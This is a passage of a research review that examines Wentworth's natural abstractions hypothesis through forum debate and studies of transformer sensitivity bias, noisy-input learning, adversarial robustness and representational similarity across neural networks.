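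This works only if Alice and Bob together see every coin and make almost no mistakes. If they misread one coin in a million on average, they get the parity right about 57% of the time. If they misread one in a billion, they get it right 99.9% of the time. Better instruments can therefore make a feature shareable without making it less sensitive.

Computers all over the world routinely agree on the values of functions that are very sensitive to detail. A cryptographic hash, for example, is a short fingerprint of a file, designed so that changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. Software publishers post these fingerprints so that people can check their downloads, and the check works because the fingerprints are so sensitive.

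Digital copying itself depends on insensitive features, though. *Natural Abstractions* points out that the voltages on a computer's chips predict what it will do almost as well as all its electrons would, and that one can usually ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a logical circuit. Whether a voltage counts as 0 or 1 hardly depends on any single electron, which is why the bits survive copying. Wentworth's requirement therefore still holds at the physical level. But once agents have reliable bits, they can share any function of those bits that they can compute, so the requirement excludes far fewer features than the counting theorem suggests.

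Agents also need some shared concepts before they can use language to share more. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents who start with the same probabilities, and whose current estimates are common knowledge between them, must have the same estimate even if they have seen different evidence. But to exchange estimates, they need a common term for what they are estimating. One commenter imagined showing a cat a post about natural latents. Even if the cat trusted that the post was important, it could not know what the post was about. Insensitivity better explains the concepts agents start with than everything they can share later.

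### How much depends on the observer

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when agents share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone with only a sense of smell would presumably form very different concepts from someone who can see.

Wentworth replied that the more agents' senses differ, the more capable they must be before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them. Another commenter pointed out that some people who are deaf and blind understand speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma. They use the same concepts as everyone else, although they receive the information through touch.

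These replies are persuasive, but they rely on an argument other than insensitivity. Missing data constrains agents most when their instruments are poor and they can't share observations. Wentworth expects the most convergence among highly capable agents, which are best able to fill gaps in their data. So usefulness has to explain most of their convergence.

The post's example about goals is a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. One agent gets points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another gets points for black pixels in the central square and white ones around the rim. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while the second will have no use for them. One commenter replied that if the two agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts too, to predict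 the other's moves.

Wentworth accepts that a narrow agent may use only some of the natural abstractions. He grants that an agent could in principle do without them by simulating every particle, but he thinks that correct reasoning that takes little computation has to use them. He also said that agents with very different goals and constraints should still converge if they are general and capable enough, and that a failure to converge would count against his hypothesis.

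Another critic asked Wentworth about an agent that cares only where one particular gas molecule will be, which seems to make pressure and temperature irrelevant. Wentworth answered that, because the gas is chaotic, pressure, volume and temperature still summarise everything the agent can use to predict the molecule's later position. The critic replied that this depends on how precisely the agent can measure the gas, and Wentworth agreed. They also agreed that capable agents would keep extending what they can observe and would probably end up with similar concepts, although the critic wanted a more quantitative argument for this.

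By this point, the two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Both accept that an agent's senses and goals affect which concepts it uses, but they differ over how many concepts the world makes worth using. A commenter on the second exchange argued that the gas is a misleading example because it has only one useful summary, whereas a realistic situation may have a huge number of equally good ones at different scales, too many for any agent to learn. Some of these might also depend on many simpler concepts that another agent doesn't have. Wentworth expects every environment to have a specific, discrete set of concepts, from which weaker agents use different selections. Eisenstat's theory of condensation offers some support for Wentworth's view where it applies. According to the informal summary in *elementary condensation*, the theory implies that there is a right answer to what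 the concepts in some data are.

Alex Altair, who discussed the pixel game with the post's author, suggested measuring how far apart two agents' goals have to be before their concepts differ greatly. If small changes in goals produced only small changes in concepts, and large changes in concepts required exponentially different goals, it would make sense to call the concepts natural even though some strange agent could always lack them. The author knew of no work that had tried this. Doing so would require a way to measure the distance between two goals and between two sets of concepts.

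## Whether trained neural networks learn and share insensitive features

Concepts are easier to compare between neural networks than between people, because researchers can choose the data each network sees and record everything it computes. They can therefore test whether learning favours insensitive functions, and whether separately trained networks agree more when their features are insensitive.

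### Why parity is hard to learn

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. Gradient descent does this in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the average error on the training examples. This works only if a slightly better network makes noticeably smaller errors, which is usually not the case when the network is learning parity.

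Suppose the target y is the parity of an unknown subset of n inputs, written as +1 or −1. Let h be the network's output and θ one of its parameters. The slope of the average squared error is

2·E[h·∂h/∂θ] − 2·E[y·∂h/∂θ].

Only the second term depends on the target. Apart from the factor of −2, it is one of the 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients of ∂h/∂θ. The squares of these coefficients add up to the average square of ∂h/∂θ, so with 20 inputs the average squared coefficient is about a millionth of that total. An estimate from fewer than about a million examples would be mostly sampling noise and would give almost no information about which way to change θ. If the parity involves only four of the 20 inputs, there are 4,845 possible subsets, and networks sometimes find the right one.

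This doesn't explain why transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have trouble with the parity of all the inputs, since in that case there is only one subset to consider. Older recurrent networks learn this function easily because they read one input at a time and can update the parity as they go.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to how transformers combine information. A transformer combines its inputs by taking weighted averages, and changing one of n inputs typically shifts such an average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify these small shifts until each one reverses the output. It can do this with layer normalisation, which divides a set of values by their standard deviation and so greatly magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is close to zero. But a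 slight change to the parameters moves the standard deviation away from zero, and most of the magnification disappears.

Hahn and Rofin proved that in a wide enough transformer that computes parity, even tiny random changes to the parameters cause an average squared error of about 1 on very long inputs. The correct outputs are +1 and −1, so a network that always answered 0 would do about as well. They also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and then perturbed the parameters slightly. The resulting error grew steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for majority and for copying the first bit.

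Transformers can avoid this problem by writing down intermediate results. If the network first outputs the parity of one input, then of two, and so on, each result depends only on the previous result and one new input. Hahn and Rofin found that the parameters then tolerated small changes even with about 300 inputs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication and finding a median as other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. Transformers can also learn some moderately sensitive functions, such as decoding QR codes (*Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*, 2025). So a bias toward insensitive functions doesn't prevent these networks from using sensitive ones, much as Alice and Bob could work out a parity by exchanging messages.

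### What transformers prefer when the data leave a choice

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, showing them the outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. The transformers filled in the rest with functions less sensitive than the true ones, and the fewer examples they had, the less sensitive the result. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that even before training, transformers with random parameters compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network.

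Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues extended this to images and text in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025, first released in 2024). They added random noise to one patch of an image, or to the network's encoding of one piece of a word, and recorded how often the network's answer changed.

| Task | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 0.1% and 0.5% | 8% to 37% |
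| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.2% | 15% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 3% | 9% |

The amount of noise differs between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On CIFAR-10, all the networks fitted the training photographs about equally well, so a poorer fit doesn't explain the transformers' lower sensitivity.

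Vasudeva and colleagues also tested whether a small transformer would rely on a few inputs or pool many. Each example contained one or more telltale tokens that revealed the label, and weaker tokens whose majority also revealed it. In one version, there were three telltale tokens, and the five weaker ones split three to two. Replacing a random token never changed the answer of a rule based on the telltale tokens, but changed the majority's answer 29% of the time, and the network used the telltale tokens. In another version, there was one telltale token, and the 17 weaker ones split twelve to five. The network then used the majority, whose answer was now less likely to change than that of the telltale rule when a random token was replaced.

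This is good evidence that transformers are biased towards insensitivity itself, rather than simply towards using few inputs. It also suggests why a learner might pool evidence from across an image when single pixels are unreliable.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied what share of parameter settings produces each kind of function. They counted the strings on which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity and functions that depend on a single input have no such strings, while majority has a huge number.

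They proved that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings once the input length N is large enough, where D is the number of values the network stores at each position and L is the number of layers. For the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, a language model with D = 4,096 and L = 32, this is about N⁵⁹. On long enough inputs, a random transformer will therefore compute neither parity nor a single-input function. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a positive share of settings compute majority.

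Ruling out single-input functions would solve Wentworth's problem with the lone pixel, but the theorem applies only at unspecified, possibly enormous lengths, and transformers readily learned to copy the first input at moderate ones. N⁵⁹ is also a vanishing share of the 2ᴺ possible strings as N grows, so a function could meet the bound and still behave like parity on nearly all of them. The experiments are stronger evidence, because most strings had low sensitivity under all four methods that Kövér and colleagues used to choose random parameters.

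Other kinds of simplicity don't have this effect. In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) analysed layers of randomly chosen logic functions, where each function takes every output of the layer below as input. With two inputs and one layer feeding a final function, each of the two constant functions appears 16.6% of the time, AND appears 5.3% of the time, and parity and copying one input each appear 4.1% of the time. A function's probability depends only on the number of 1s in its truth table, so this system favours functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, but parity is as likely as a function that depends on a single input. A general preference for simple functions therefore isn't enough to explain what transformers do.

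### Learning from inputs that are partly wrong

In most of these experiments, the networks learned from perfect data. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, came closer to Wentworth's starting point by flipping some of the input bits during training while leaving the labels correct. They then tested the networks on inputs without flipped bits to see whether they had learned the true function.

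Damage to the inputs can change which function makes the best predictions. Suppose the true function outputs 1 if at least two of four inputs are 1, and each input is wrong 32% of the time. Someone who sees a single 1 should guess that the output is 1, because there is a 54% chance that the original string had at least two. The best rule is to answer 0 only when all four observed inputs are 0. This rule has a total influence of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true function. For random functions of n inputs, where n is large, Peters and colleagues calculated that the best predictor has a total influence of about 0.43n when 10% of inputs are wrong and 0.24n when 30% are, compared with 0.5n for the functions themselves.

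Transformers trained on 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to eight inputs, predicted labels from damaged inputs almost as well as possible but usually hadn't learned the true function. They did worse on clean inputs when the best predictor for damaged inputs was much less sensitive than the true function.

For some functions, the best way to predict the true value from noisy inputs is to apply the function itself to those inputs. This holds for majority over an odd number of inputs, which transformers learned well. At modest noise levels, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. It also holds for parity, because flipping inputs at random makes its value less certain without favouring a different rule. Transformers sometimes learned the parity of four out of 20 inputs from noisy data, so noise alone doesn't always lead learners to insensitive functions.

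To separate the transformers' own bias toward less sensitive functions from the effect of noise, Peters and colleagues built a function with a much less sensitive alternative that predicted noisy data almost as well. The transformers learned the alternative. They could learn the true function when training also rewarded sensitivity by the right amount.

These results support one part of Wentworth's reasoning, since learners with imperfect data often learn less sensitive features even when the true function is more sensitive. But the best predictor depends on how damaged the data is, so two networks trained on data with different error rates could learn different rules, each the best for its own data. Peters and colleagues compared each network with the true function but not with the other networks.

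### Robust networks look more alike inside

The main evidence that insensitivity makes networks more similar comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, a network is trained on altered images until it labels them correctly, which makes it insensitive to the worst small changes, up to a chosen size.

*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with different architectures. Ordinary photographs make such comparisons misleading because many features occur together. If one network recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears, both will respond similarly to photographs of dogs. Jones and colleagues therefore took a photograph of something else and altered it until one network represented it in nearly the same way as a photograph of a dog.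 The altered picture contained the features that this network used, but not necessarily the others. A second network that relied on different features would represent the two pictures differently.

By this test, networks with different architectures were less similar than earlier studies had suggested, but adversarial training made them more alike. *A better index of similarity*, Jones's own summary, adds that a more robust architecture became more similar to every other architecture, including non-robust ones.

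*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and more image datasets. On the altered pictures, robustness was associated with similarity throughout. On ordinary photographs, the association also held for networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, but on CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant association.

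The networks' answers were a greater problem for the hypothesis, because more robust networks agreed less often about what ordinary photographs showed. Lower accuracy may explain some of this, since adversarial training usually makes networks worse at labelling normal images, and two networks that mislabel the same image can give different wrong labels. However, Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the internal representation into a label. When they replaced it with a newly trained layer, robust networks agreed more often, even though the new layers were less accurate.

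Wentworth's argument is about agreement on a feature's value, so similar internal representations aren't enough to confirm it. Robust networks may contain the information needed to agree but use it differently.

### Fragile features that networks share

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues published an apparent counterexample in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs slightly so that a network would, for example, mistake a dog for a cat, and labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. The new labels looked wrong to people. Yet a second network trained only on these photographs and labels did much better than chance on normal photographs with correct labels. The alterations must have contained patterns that help distinguish cats from dogs in normal photographs, and the second network had learned to use them.

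Separate networks evidently share some of these fragile patterns. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that adversarial examples made for one network often fool networks with other architectures, although making those networks output a particular wrong label is harder. A related paper, *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), suggests that a slightly robust network may reveal features used by all non-robust networks trained on the same kind of data.

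The difference between average-case and worst-case sensitivity largely resolves this conflict. If a network's output were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, random noise would typically have to be about √3,072, or 55, times larger than a carefully chosen change to affect the output as much. A pattern that predicts "cat" across thousands of photographs must persist despite the usual differences between them in lighting, angle and background, even if someone who knows the network can disrupt it with a barely visible change.

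Such patterns can therefore satisfy Wentworth's requirement that agents usually agree. They don't show that agents can share features that ordinary gaps in their data would destroy. But because networks can share these patterns while people seem not to use them, an insensitive feature found in several networks isn't necessarily a human concept.

### Inputs that only one network considers equivalent

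Another way to compare networks is to find out which details each is insensitive to. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues created images and sounds that produced nearly the same activity in a network as natural ones did. They called these model metamers, after the term for different mixtures of light that look the same colour. People often couldn't recognise metamers that matched the activity in a network's later layers at all, and other networks often had trouble too. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but did not remove the difference between networks and people.

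In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) measured this effect between pairs of networks. They began with random pixels and adjusted them until one network represented the result almost exactly as it represented a real photograph. Then they measured how similarly a second network represented the two images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the worst case, they searched for generated images that still matched the photograph in the first network but differed from it as much as possible in the second.

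The networks in each pair had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. They differed only in their random starting parameters. The ranges in the table cover both directions of comparison.

| Pair of networks | Similarity on real photographs | Typical counterparts | Worst-case counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Both with adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 |

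On real photographs, the two kinds of pair look about equally similar. On typical counterparts, the adversarially trained networks gave the same label about 90% of the time, compared with 35% to 52% for the ordinary networks. In the worst case, neither kind of pair has much in common. Adversarial training protects against small changes to real images, but the search for the worst case starts from random pixels and can end up very far from any photograph.

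The distinction between average and worst cases explains only some of these results. The ordinary networks often disagreed about the typical counterparts, even though nobody chose these to make the second network fail. Average agreement also depends on which inputs are included. Two networks can agree on nearly all the photographs they are likely to see and still ignore different things in images that no camera would produce. This isn't a problem for Wentworth if agents only have to share words for everyday scenes, but it would matter if one of them later encountered or created very unusual ones.

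The drop in agreement that Klabunde and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because it occurred on ordinary photographs. Making a network less sensitive in the worst case evidently doesn't guarantee more agreement in the average case.

### When the training data differ

Every pair of networks that Klabunde and colleagues compared had learned from the same collection of photographs. This limits what we can infer from their results about agents with different data.

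Nanda and colleagues varied the data by training one network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, which has different photographs and 100 categories. With ordinary training, the two networks' early layers overlapped more in what they ignored than their later layers did. Adversarial training substantially increased this overlap in every layer. This is perhaps the most favourable result for the idea that insensitivity helps agents share features. But the training method also mattered. Networks made similarly robust by three different techniques overlapped only moderately, even when trained on the same photographs.

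In another experiment, they trained a series of networks on 5,000 photographs, then 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. Consecutive networks became more similar as the collections grew, until the similarity levelled off. This may partly reflect how much of their data the networks shared, since the second was trained on twice as many photographs as the first, and the last on only an eighth more than the one before it.

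In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a common representation of the world that produces the data. According to Klabunde and colleagues' summary of the evidence, representations become more alike especially as networks grow or learn several tasks. This resembles Wentworth's expectation that more capable agents will converge most, but it doesn't show that insensitivity is the cause. Larger networks may also become more alike because they all predict the same things more accurately.

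None of these studies tests whether two learners with different gaps in their data are more likely to share a feature if it is less sensitive. The studies of adversarial training compare whole networks, while the argument is about individual features. The artificial task that Vasudeva and colleagues designed could be adapted to test this, because it includes several rules of known sensitivity that predict the label equally well. Researchers could hide different tokens from two networks during training, then check which rules both had learned and how often the networks agreed on new examples. As a control, they could train both networks on complete data. If the networks learned the same insensitive rules just as often with complete data, their shared tendency to learn such rules would explain the overlap better than the gaps in their data.
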